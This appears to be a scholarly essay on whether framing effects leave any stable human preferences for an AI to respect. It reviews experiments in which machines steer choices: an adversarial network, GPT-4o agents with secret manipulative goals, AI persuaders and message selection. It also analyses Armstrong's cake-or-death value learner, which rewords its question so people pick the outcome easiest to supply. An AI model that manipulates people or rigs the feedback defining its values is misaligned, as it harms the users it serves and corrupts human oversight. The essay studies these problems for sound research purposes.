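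*Selten's index* is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly minus the share of the menu that it allows. A theory that allows every option is always right but scores zero. $P^*$ never contradicts a choice used to construct it, so here the index depends only on how much it rules out. If it allows one option from a menu of two, it scores 0.5, and if it allows one from a menu of four, it scores 0.75. This is why the highest possible value differs between the data sets.

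The last row greatly weakens the grocery result. Simulated households that filled their baskets at random scored 0.94, almost as high as the real ones. This is probably because a person can rarely afford the basket from an expensive month in a cheap month, so the data often show one basket chosen over the other but never the reverse. $P^*$ then ranks the pair because there was hardly any opportunity for a reversal. The proof that $P^*$ has no cycles also requires choices from every possible menu. The grocery data lack these, and $P^*$ did have cycles for 19 percent of households.

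The students provide better evidence. They score about twice as high as random choosers. Among the simulated students, 94 percent had at most half of a complete ranking, compared with 9 percent of the real students who had cycles. This fits Bernheim and Rangel's premise that people's choices are fairly coherent apart from the anomalies, at least when nobody is trying to provoke them.

Bouacida and Martin also tested a stricter rule, Nishimura's *transitive core*. It keeps a ranking of $x$ above $y$ only if everything chosen over $x$ is also chosen over $y$, and $x$ is chosen over everything that $y$ is chosen over. Its rankings never formed a cycle in either data set. It left slightly more options, 1.38 for the students and 1.60 for the households, so its guidance was still fairly precise.

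### Nobody was looking for reversals

These results are compatible with Mandler's theorem partly because they concern individuals. Ann would do very well on Bouacida and Martin's test, because if we recorded her choices among a few dozen scattered bundles, few pairs would fall in the narrow band where her frames disagree, and $P^*$ would rank nearly all the others. Judged by $P^*$, there could still be no trade between her and Ben that improved on what they had.

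The more important reason is that nobody searched for frames that would make these people change their minds. Manzini and Mariotti varied which plans were on the menu, not how persuasively they described each plan. Packaging and hunger probably affected the grocery purchases, but no one tested thousands of presentations on one shopper to find one that would reverse a particular preference. Bouacida and Martin caution that the rule could give less guidance where framing is "more actively manipulated".

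Such a search would mainly add direct reversals. In an earlier working paper with nearly the same data, Bouacida and Martin (2017) found that people with more direct reversals scored lower on Selten's index, with a correlation of −0.98 for the students and −0.75 for the households. The students' correlation is almost mechanical, since each reversal removes one pair from a ranking that would otherwise be complete.

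The loss of guidance also depends on which pair a reversal deletes. Suppose a student ranks four plans. If a frame reverses her top two, $P^*$ no longer picks a single plan from any of the four menus that contain both. If a frame reverses her bottom two, this happens only on the menu that offers just those two. Ordinary biases aren't aimed at particular pairs, but a search could target the best options and so do more damage with each frame it found.

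Even a few additional ordinary choices can overturn some rankings. Bouacida and Martin withheld between one and four menus at a time, built the ranking from the others, and checked it against the withheld choices. The score fell substantially, and for the students this was mainly because they sometimes chose a plan that the ranking had placed below another on the same menu.

Across all 22 choices, the students with cycles reversed an average of 2.4 of their 12 pairs without anyone trying to make them. A search would have to reverse the other 9.6 to cause complete collapse.

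## Experiments in which machines learned to steer human choices

Premise 3 of the objection is that a superhuman search would find a reversing frame for almost any ranking. No published experiment seems to have tried this on people's firm preferences using wording alone, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions. Researchers have trained a machine to steer people's choices in simple games, told chatbots to talk people into bad purchases, and pitted language models against champion debaters. The machines usually succeeded, but mostly by means other than framing.

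### An adversary trained on an imitation of people

In an early demonstration, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate people by predicting each participant's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that it carried information forward from one step to the next. They then froze the network and trained a second system, the *adversary*, to steer it. The adversary learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), scoring points whenever the network behaved as the researchers wanted. The adversary faced people only after this training, because training on people directly would have been too slow and required too many participants.

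The objection involves a similar procedure, in which an assistant tests frames on a prediction of how the minister would respond rather than on the minister herself. But the adversary's tools were very different from frames.

In one task, participants chose repeatedly between a square on the left and a square on the right and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to steer people toward a target square, which the researchers had picked in advance, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. The imitation learned from 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

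The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It first let participants find rewards on the target square. Once they had settled there, it used up the other square's quota without anyone noticing, by assigning rewards to that square when participants were unlikely to choose it.

In a second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no data on how each person was responding. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

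The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could pass any amount of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant passed on, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. Another version, trained to equalize earnings, narrowed the gap between the two players, so the same method can also be used for benign purposes.

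The adversary controlled rewards and sequences in simple tasks, but it did not reword choices about which people had settled preferences. People in the first task wanted cents throughout and had no reason to care which square they came from. Someone who had seen the left square pay and the right square fail to pay had a good reason to choose left, even though the adversary had arranged those payouts. The rare shapes caused slips, and the investors misjudged their partner. None of these results shows that anyone reversed a preference between the same two options.

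The study is more relevant to how well a search against a predicted person carries over to a real one. The adversary got the imitation of people to choose the target 76.4 percent of the time, somewhat more than real people did. It also had to be trained against the right model. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm moved the imitation to only 58.1 percent, and one trained against the imitation moved the algorithm to only 55.2 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push its model into situations unlike any in the training data, where the predictions are poor. Similarly, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that images altered to fool machines also influence people, but far less.

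Extensive training may not have been necessary. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to test whether quantitative models could steer choices in this kind of task better than psychological rules of thumb. The winning entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), was a hand-designed rule. It assigned rewards to the target square in an easily spotted pattern and broke off the pattern whenever the participant tried the other square. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate the trained adversary had reached with different participants.

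People also vary widely around these averages. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of such attacks by George, Iyer and colleagues, classifies 36 percent of participants as resistant.

### Rewording, informing and changing incentives

Suppose an assistant is trying to get the health minister to switch from the sure program to the gamble. It could talk about the 400 deaths instead of the 200 survivors, which rewords facts she already has. It could tell her that the vaccine behind the sure program failed a recent trial, which gives her new information. Or it could offer her a larger budget if she picks the gamble, which changes her incentives.

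Only the rewording reverses her choice between the same options. The news about the vaccine, like any new fact about the options, gives her a different choice to make. So does the budget offer, because a gamble with extra money attached is a different option from the gamble alone. If she switches in either of these cases, her ranking of the original options can stay the same, so the switch removes nothing from $P^*$.

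Arguments are harder to classify. An argument that uses only facts she already knew leaves the options unchanged, but it may point out a consequence she had missed. Most people would then say she had learned something, and they might want her new answer to replace the old one rather than cancel it. Whether such a frame should count is a question about pruning.

Some wordings also change beliefs without stating any facts. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing brand whose slogan carries no information about a particular jacket but still affects what customers expect of it. The paper also cites an experiment in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name apparently changed what players believed rather than what they wanted.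 So before calling a switch a reversal, a researcher has to check that readers of both wordings believe the same things about the options. DeKay spelled out both sides of every program to check for this kind of problem.

*Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models tends to conflate framing with persuasion and with changes of fact. The same caution applies to experiments on people. Dezfouli's adversary steered choices through rewards, feedback and the order of events. In the conversational experiments below, machines influenced people largely by supplying claims and arguments, although these experiments are often taken as evidence of how easily machines can frame our choices.

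### Chatbots with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people talk to one of three versions of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The neutral version was meant to help. The manipulative version had a secret goal of steering people toward one harmful option. The third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

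Each participant worked through scenarios that were either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a probable scam, an over-budget product, and a cheap product that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

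In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 60 percent with the agent that had the tactics. With the neutral agent, the rate was 28.3 percent in the paper's results but 35.8 percent in its abstract, so manipulation raised the rate by about 25 to 33 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3 percent with the manipulative agent, 41.5 percent with the agent that had the tactics and 12.8 percent with the neutral agent.

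The list of tactics therefore made almost no difference to which option people finally chose. It strengthened the agent's influence on their ratings in the financial scenarios and weakened it in the emotional ones. The near-absence of an effect on choices is mild evidence against the idea that any system that looks for powerful ways of presenting a choice will easily find them. The evidence is only mild because GPT-4o may have been using many of these tactics without the list, neither agent tested alternative messages and kept the best, and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

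These switches should not count as reversals, because the agents could make claims about the products, and the agent with the tactics sometimes fabricated information. The preferences were also hardly firm, since participants were choosing among unbranded, imaginary products for a hypothetical user whose needs the researchers had written down.

### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that machines can move opinions. It reports four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the average shift compared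 with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and competed for cash prizes. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

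In a fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true made little difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly through facts and evidence.

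One result comes closer to a reversal. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the human persuaders. Some of these people would probably have crossed the midpoint on a second rating anyway, and someone who moves from 45 to 55 has crossed it without changing much. Still, if arguments from known facts count as frames, half an hour with a current chatbot may remove many of a person's rankings on political questions. We can learn very little from these conversations if only rewording counts, because people had heard dozens of new claims by the time they switched.

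### What selecting the best message adds

The objection is about search, so the most relevant studies are those where a system generates many messages and keeps the one that works best. *Artificial Influence* (2023) listed this method among the reasons AI might persuade better than people, and compared it to having a team of speechwriters and using whichever speech tests best.

As part of a study with 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more persuasive chatbots became when they selected replies using a scoring model. The researchers trained this model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment) and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the average shift in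 opinion by 2.3 points with open-source models. With leading commercial models, it added 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

Framing doesn't explain all of this modest gain. For the open-source models, the selected replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the additional claims would explain only about a third of a point, so most of the gain may have come from better claims or better wording, which the experiment can't separate.

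A larger search would increase the gain, but perhaps not by much. If the effects of candidate replies follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Under that assumption, going from 12 candidates to a million would triple the gain, from 2.3 points to about 7.

This estimate could easily be wrong. A few rare replies might be far more powerful than a normal distribution allows, and premise 3 is about those rare cases. A search that builds on whatever worked would also beat one that draws candidates at random. Hackenburg and colleagues think their procedure understates what selection can do, since it compared only replies written under the same instructions. But picking the top score out of a million favors replies that the scoring model overrates, so the real gain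 could be smaller than predicted.

Tailoring messages to the individual added even less in the same study, about 0.4 points on average, although other researchers have found larger effects. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, and a chatbot could guess this from their politics, demographics and stated reasons, tailoring should have added more. A system that had observed one person for years might guess better.

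A search over framings depends on predicting how people will respond to each message, and current models are not obviously good at that. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested whether language models could tell, from paraphrases, which of two messages had changed someone's mind. They were right 50 to 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The paraphrasing may have removed the wording that made the original message persuasive.

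Researchers are starting to use simulated people because testing many wordings on real ones is expensive. Dütting and colleagues had language models propose slogans, estimate how customers would perceive them, and use those estimates to improve the slogans. They also proved that, if everything else about the seller's communication is fixed, the payoff from a frame can jump as the customer's beliefs change. Whether a nearly indifferent customer buys depends on a tiny difference in belief, so a small error in estimating that belief can lead to the wrong prediction.

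Simulated people can also respond to framing when real people don't. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the wording of a topic affected people's initial beliefs on two topics but had no significant effect on how far those beliefs then moved. When three language models simulated the same people, wording significantly affected how far beliefs moved on at least one topic in each model. A search using simulated people like these would find frames that work only on the simulation.

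### Attitude strength and competing frames

People who have no view on a question are easy to sway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that many of their answers were hardly related. A "reversal" in someone like this does not overturn a ranking, because the person never had one.

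Firm preferences might be much more resistant to framing, but we risk making this true by definition. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference. If we use that test to decide which preferences are genuine, we can't then cite their consistency as a discovery. The other signs they list, such as stability over time and predicting what a person does, are more useful here because a researcher can measure them before trying any frames.

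The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about firm preferences because their designs favored ones that were easier to change. Hackenburg's debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and the earlier study began with issues with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in either direction.

The follow-up suggests that people's earlier views still had some influence on them. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This decline would reassure someone worried about lasting manipulation. A preference that changes briefly and then reverts still isn't invariant, though, because the unanimity rule depends only on what a person would choose under a given frame.

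Competition between frames also limits their power. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied opinions about managing urban growth and about letting an extremist group hold a rally. Some participants saw a frame from one side, and others saw competing frames, such as free speech and public safety for the rally. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. People who saw strong frames from opposite sides tended to end up with opinions in between.

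These frames drew attention to different considerations, so they were closer to arguments than to rewordings. The result also helps the unanimity rule less than it seems to. If the minister would choose the gamble after hearing only about deaths, the ranking is lost, even if she would return to the sure program after hearing both sides, because adding a frame never restores a ranking.

Finally, the average effects of presentation are often small. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented that are meant to improve decisions. After correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations. The disease problem shows a much larger effect, but only when its two programs are closely matched.

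### From a group's average to one person's preference

A group's average rating can move a long way without reversing any firm preference. If an AI raises everyone's rating of a proposal by 14 points, only people who started near the middle change sides, while someone who goes from 20 to 34 still opposes it.

However, a small average gap can also hide many reversals. With DeKay's complete descriptions, for example, 25 percent of choices went to the gamble under the gain wording and 35 percent under the loss wording. If each person has a settled answer to each version, these averages are consistent with anywhere from about 10 to about 60 percent of people switching between versions. The low figure holds if everyone who gambles under the gain wording also gambles under the loss wording. The high figure holds if nobody gambles under both, in which case about 25 percent switch one way and 35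 percent the other, and most of the switches cancel out in the average.

The objection requires only one reversing frame for each person and ranking, and the frame can be different each time. If a frame switches one reader in a thousand to the gamble and another to the sure program, its average effect is zero, but neither reader's ranking is frame-invariant. So a small average effect is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it seems, and a large one is weaker evidence for it.

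An experiment could measure reversals directly. Researchers might ask several hundred people to choose which of two charities should receive \$50, for many pairs of charities, and carry out some of the choices so that the answers matter. Before trying any frames, they would measure how firm each preference is, perhaps by repeating each question a few weeks later and finding out how much more the rejected charity would have to receive before the person switched. Someone who would send \$50 to a malaria charity rather than \$500 to an opera house has a firm preference by a standard that doesn't depend on framing.

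A system would then search for rewordings that reverse each choice. It could draft thousands, rank them using a model trained on that person's earlier answers, show her the most promising, and learn from her responses. So that only the framing varied, the researchers would keep a complete list of facts about both charities on the screen and discard any message that added a claim or offered a reward. They would also quiz a separate group of readers to check that the messages left them with the same factual beliefs. One comparison group would see random rewordings, to show how much the search adds, and another would answer the plain question equally often.

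The plain-question group is needed because people sometimes answer wrongly by mistake. Someone who does so 5 percent of the time, whatever the wording, has a 92 percent chance of appearing to reverse at least once in fifty questions. The researchers should count a reversal only if the same frame works again on two later occasions while the plain wording still gets the original answer. With that rule, random mistakes would produce a false reversal for fewer than one ranking in a hundred. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, so the researchers would have to spread the questions over weeks and mix them with others.

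The useful result is the share of rankings that survive as the search tries more frames, plotted separately for weak and firm preferences. If the curve for firm preferences levels off, many of them may have no reversing frame that such a system could find. If it keeps falling, premise 3 becomes much more plausible. The average reversal rate can't distinguish these cases, as the earlier survival arithmetic showed. A confirmed reversal would show that one person's particular ranking depends on framing, but a stronger system might still reverse a ranking that survived the experiment.

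## Armstrong's value learner that words its own question

The unanimity rule treats a reversal as a conflict between two of a person's choices. A designer could instead deny that the choices conflict. Perhaps the health minister wants the sure program when the question is about survivors and the gamble when it is about deaths, much as a person can want soup in winter and salad in summer. If the frame is part of what she chooses, no frame can reverse her preference, and a superhuman search for reversals would find none.

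Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, devised a case that shows what a machine might do with preferences like these. The machine is a *value learner*, an AI system that starts out unsure what people value and must learn this from them while acting on what it has learned.

### Cake or death

The case takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. In the original version, from *Cake, or death!*, the learner thinks it equally likely that people value cake and that they value death. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first without penalty. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still consider both values equally likely, and three deaths will have an expected value of $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$, so it doesn't ask. The flaw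 is that the learner changes its view of what is valuable only when it hears the answer, even if it has already predicted that answer correctly.

In a later version, the learner can also choose its words. If it asks a dull question, people say "cake", and if it asks a sufficiently seductive one, they say "death". Suppose the learner assumes that people are rational, so that whatever they choose is what they most prefer. No utility function that depends only on cake and death can fit both answers. But the two occasions also differ in the question asked, and a utility function that takes the question into account fits perfectly:

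| | After the dull question | After the seductive question |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 |
| Death | 0 | 1 |

The learner predicts every answer correctly, so more answers of the same kind would only confirm its model. Suppose, for illustration, that supplying a cake subtracts 0.3 from its score and supplying death subtracts nothing. It then scores $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for asking the dull question and supplying cake, but 1 for asking the seductive question and supplying death. It therefore asks the seductive question and kills people, which its model counts as giving them exactly what they want.

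Armstrong considered a simple fix, which was to treat the question as one of the learner's own actions and not let preferences depend on it. He thought this would fail because a spoken question is also a pattern of vibrations in the air, so the learner could fit the same answers by inferring that people prefer death when those vibrations are present.

With only two questions, the learner picks whichever answer is easier to satisfy. If it could search over framings, it could pick the easiest outcome that any wording would get people to choose. The same search that would leave the unanimity rule with no preferences to use would therefore give this learner more outcomes to choose from. The experiments in the previous section showed that it is uncertain how far a real machine could steer people's answers, but the learner has an incentive to steer them whenever two wordings produce different answers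 and one is easier to satisfy.

The table also assumes that cake after the dull question is worth as much as death after the seductive one, since it scores both as 1. People's answers show only that they rank cake above death after the dull question and death above cake after the seductive one. If cake after the dull question were worth 1.5 instead, the dull question would score higher, 1.2 to 1. The learner's choice of question therefore depends on a comparison that nobody has made. Asking people to make it would require a third question, and their reply would add a third column to the table.

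### Would a sensible learner do this?

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced the motive for manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, raised the problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, methods that infer someone's values from their behavior. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor objected in the comments.

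Their objection was that these methods normally treat a person's values as fixed before the AI does anything and her answers as evidence about them, so changing the question can affect the evidence but not the values. Christiano added that a learner convinced that people always report their values correctly would also have to believe it couldn't influence their reports, so it would have no reason to try.

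Taylor illustrated the point with heroin. Suppose the learner assigns a 40 percent chance that a person likes heroin, in which case giving it to her is worth 5, and a 60 percent chance that she dislikes it, in which case giving it to her is worth −5. It also assigns an 80 percent chance that she will report her taste correctly, whether or not she has had any heroin. Giving her heroin then has an expected value of $0.4(5) + 0.6(-5) = -1$ and produces no better information than leaving her alone, so the learner doesn't give it to her.

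Taylor's learner behaves well partly because it wrongly predicts that a person it had drugged would probably still say she disliked heroin. Armstrong replied that a learner might correctly predict that she would ask for more, and conclude that she likes heroin *if X happens*, where X is some minor event that occurs only when the AI forces heroin on her. This preference can be fixed before the AI acts, as the objection requires. The learner also correctly predicts that it can change what she says.

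Christiano and Taylor found this design strange because it seemed to use one model to predict behavior and another to infer values, and they knew of nobody who had proposed that. But the cake-or-death table does both, so this criticism doesn't seem to apply. Their objection works better as advice to designers, who could exclude utility functions that depend on the question. No remaining utility function would then fit both answers, so the learner couldn't treat everyone as rational and would have to count some answers as mistakes.

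Deciding which ones are mistakes is the hard part. Taylor pointed out that even unlimited data may not settle this, since people who like apples behave just like people who dislike them but irrationally act as if they liked them. Christiano was himself skeptical that anyone could build a good enough model of how behavior relates to values. Another commenter thought the methods were only meant to learn people's narrower, shorter-term preferences. That would reduce the stakes, but even a preference between two lunches can depend on how the question is worded.

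### A learner that passes the formal test

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out formal conditions that a learning process should meet. A process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can shift, on average, the values it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if those values depend only on facts about the environment, so the learner can discover but not alter them. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

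Their running example is a child who lets a parent decide its career. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Being a banker gives a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 by the doctor's. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either standard. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It accepts a loss by both standards to choose which one will apply. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be made to waste reward in this way by relabeling its rewards.

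Writing the frame into the option defeats this test. Suppose the child is certain from the start that its reward is 9 if it asks the mother and becomes a banker, and 1 if it asks the father and becomes a doctor. It has nothing to learn, so its actions can't influence its values, and the process counts as uninfluenceable. But the child still asks the mother. The same is true of the learner with the cake-or-death table. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from a combined reward function of this kind whether the process behind it was riggable, and they confine their analysis to the learning process rather than the resulting behavior.

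As a repair, they propose defining a person's values by what she would have said if the learner had followed some default course of action. In their simulations, the default is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct career is whatever the mother recommends. This removes the learner's incentive to seek a different answer. The health minister's values would be those she would have expressed in reply to a default question. The assistant could no longer gain by rewording the question, but whoever chose the default would have chosen her frame. Designers would also have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking, because a process that people can modify while it runs can almost certainly be rigged.

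### Why choices would stop guiding anyone

Bernheim and Rangel considered the same escape and rejected it for a different reason. They accept that an analyst could describe virtually any feature of a decision as a characteristic of the options. But if the analyst did this with every feature, each option would occur in exactly one situation, and a person's choices in one situation would give little useful guidance about any other.

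$P^*$ gives contradictory rankings of options like these. "Cake after the dull question" and "death after the seductive question" are never available together, so it is trivially true that she never chooses either one when the other is available, and $P^*$ ranks each above the other. The assumption that every finite set of options appears on some menu normally prevents this, but an analyst who includes the question in the option can no longer make that assumption. $P^*$ then gives guidance only within a single frame, which can help an assistant that has already asked its question but not one that is deciding how to ask.

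The analyst needs a way to decide which features belong to the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. A feature that concerns only what she will experience stays the same, so it can be part of the option. If a feature concerns, even partly, how she makes the choice, it changes because someone else is now choosing, and so it belongs to the frame.

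In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a planner has to give someone either a red car or a green car. The color is the same whoever picks the car, so the planner can sensibly be guided by which one the recipient would pick. The number of survivors in the disease problem also stays the same whoever chooses, but the wording of a question to the minister does not, because nobody asks her anything if the assistant decides for her. Bernheim and Rangel also think it would defy common sense to treat an arbitrary number at the top of the page as part of the option.

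The seductive question is a frame on this test, and nobody has to judge it manipulative to reach that result. An assistant could decide for someone and still read the question aloud, in which case hearing it would be an experience that doesn't depend on who chose. But only the pleasure of hearing it could count as part of the option, and that pleasure is unlikely to make death worth having.

Classifying the question as a frame brings back the original problem, because the unanimity rule can't rank cake above death unless someone has grounds for excluding the seductive question. The delegation test rules out the escape from collapse and doesn't provide another.

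Timing is a harder case. Suppose someone chooses a salad on Monday for Tuesday's lunch, then chooses a burger on Tuesday. An analyst could remove the conflict by describing her choices as "a salad picked by me on Monday" and "a burger picked by me on Tuesday". But if she delegates lunch to an assistant, the options become a salad or a burger picked by the assistant, and she has never chosen between those. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the time of choice is part of the frame.

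Bernheim and Rangel discuss one way to resist this conclusion. The analyst could include the day of the choice in each option but leave out who chooses, so that the options are "a salad picked on Monday" and "a burger picked on Tuesday". The assistant would then order the salad if it decided on Monday and the burger if it decided on Tuesday. Bernheim and Rangel object that choosing on Tuesday matters because of what it does to the person who will eat the lunch, and that it has a different meaning when an assistant chooses. Even someone who accepts this can dispute which day's choice is the better guide. Monday's choice is free of temptation, but perhaps people can properly appreciate a burger only when it is in front of them. Her choices don't show which is better, and Bernheim and Rangel would keep both and accept the ambiguity. They also allow that other analysts may draw the line between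 options and frames elsewhere, on different grounds.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds a similar limit when an AI can change what a person wants. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Recording Bob's state of mind as part of the situation produces a single reward function, just as writing in the question did for cake and death, but it leaves open which of his evaluations should count. If each moment is scored by Bob's view at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so a system that plans far enough ahead will convert him. If the system may do only what Bob would consider at least as good as inaction in both states, it can do nothing. The paper also notes that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so the numbers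 alone can't determine which evaluation is right.

### Values that nobody has settled

Each of these disputes assumes there is some correct account of what the person values, even if it is hard to find. Armstrong later questioned this assumption in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. His example is a 1950 survey of Americans. When respondents were first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36 percent agreed, and 66 percent then agreed that American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90 percent supported the American journalists and 73 percent supported the communist ones.

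If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 37 percent would have accepted the communist journalists under one question order but not the other. Armstrong thought that some people had firm views about press freedom or national security, but that most had weak views about both, and the first question brought one of these to mind. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which answer expressed most people's real values, because they had not settled the matter.

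The survey doesn't quite establish this. Someone who has just demanded access for American reporters may notice that fairness requires the same for communist ones. Her second answer might then be a considered view that she had no reason to form when the questions came in the other order. The case for underdefined values is stronger where neither frame draws attention to anything relevant, as when the frames differ only in an arbitrary number.

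If Armstrong is right, fixing the learner's incentives is not enough, because an uninfluenceable learner needs facts that determine what people value, and for unsettled questions there are none. Events could settle these questions as they come up, but a sufficiently powerful AI could arrange the events. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the related point that a designer has to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences. Armstrong concluded that there will be several safe ways to fill the gaps, and that choosing among them is "not value-free". His example is whether people's drunken behavior reveals their true values. He answered by asking whether we want it to, and added that we would probably decide this while sober.

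One commenter suggested leaving people's values incoherent and building AI systems that frame the world in ways people would approve of. Armstrong replied that choosing how to frame the world for someone amounts to choosing among her values. An AI that understood her behavior well enough to do this would need precise instructions about which of her inconsistencies to preserve.

Another commenter recalled a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered sober decisions when drunk and drunken decisions when sober, and acted only on those they approved in both states. This is the unanimity rule with two frames, so the drunken self can veto any sober plan. Whether it should have that veto is the kind of choice Armstrong thought we cannot avoid.

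## Rules for excluding misleading frames, and whose judgment they contain

A designer who wants to take away the drunken self's veto has to say what is wrong with drunken choices. One objection is that drunk people often lose track of what they are agreeing to. Another is that people ought to live by their sober plans. The first is factual, and an outsider could check it without any view about how people should live, so it seems to allow a designer to exclude frames while still deferring to the person.

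Bernheim and Rangel examined several grounds for excluding frames. Excluding a frame can restore rankings, so a designer who would otherwise have few left has a strong incentive to exclude frames. If the aim is to defer to the person, it matters whether the grounds come from evidence about her or from someone else's opinion of her choices.

### Choices made without grasping the options

Bernheim and Rangel's fullest proposal is to exclude any situation in which the person is wrong about what she is choosing between. She may have noticed only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, or misjudged where an option would lead. In their example, a man chooses one option when he hears both described aloud and the other when part of the description is in writing. We would go by the choice he made after hearing everything if we learned that the room was dark, that an eye doctor had certified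 him blind, or that a brain scan had shown damage to his visual system. We can use any of this evidence without having an opinion about which option is better.

They apply the same reasoning to addiction, arguing that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's system for predicting rewards malfunction around cues the person associates with the drug. They would therefore exclude choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. Simpler evidence is often enough, such as the person saying she overlooked something or failing a short test of what she knows.

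Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it comes from a suspect situation and conflicts with what the person chooses in situations that aren't suspect. American visitors to the United Kingdom often look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and some of them are killed. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit, since the same visitors wait when they do watch the traffic.

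Deciding which facts matter still requires value judgments. Someone has to decide that the health minister must know that 400 people will die before she chooses a program, but not what color the vaccine vials are. That decision is easy, but it would be harder to say whether she must also know the victims' ages or how they will die.

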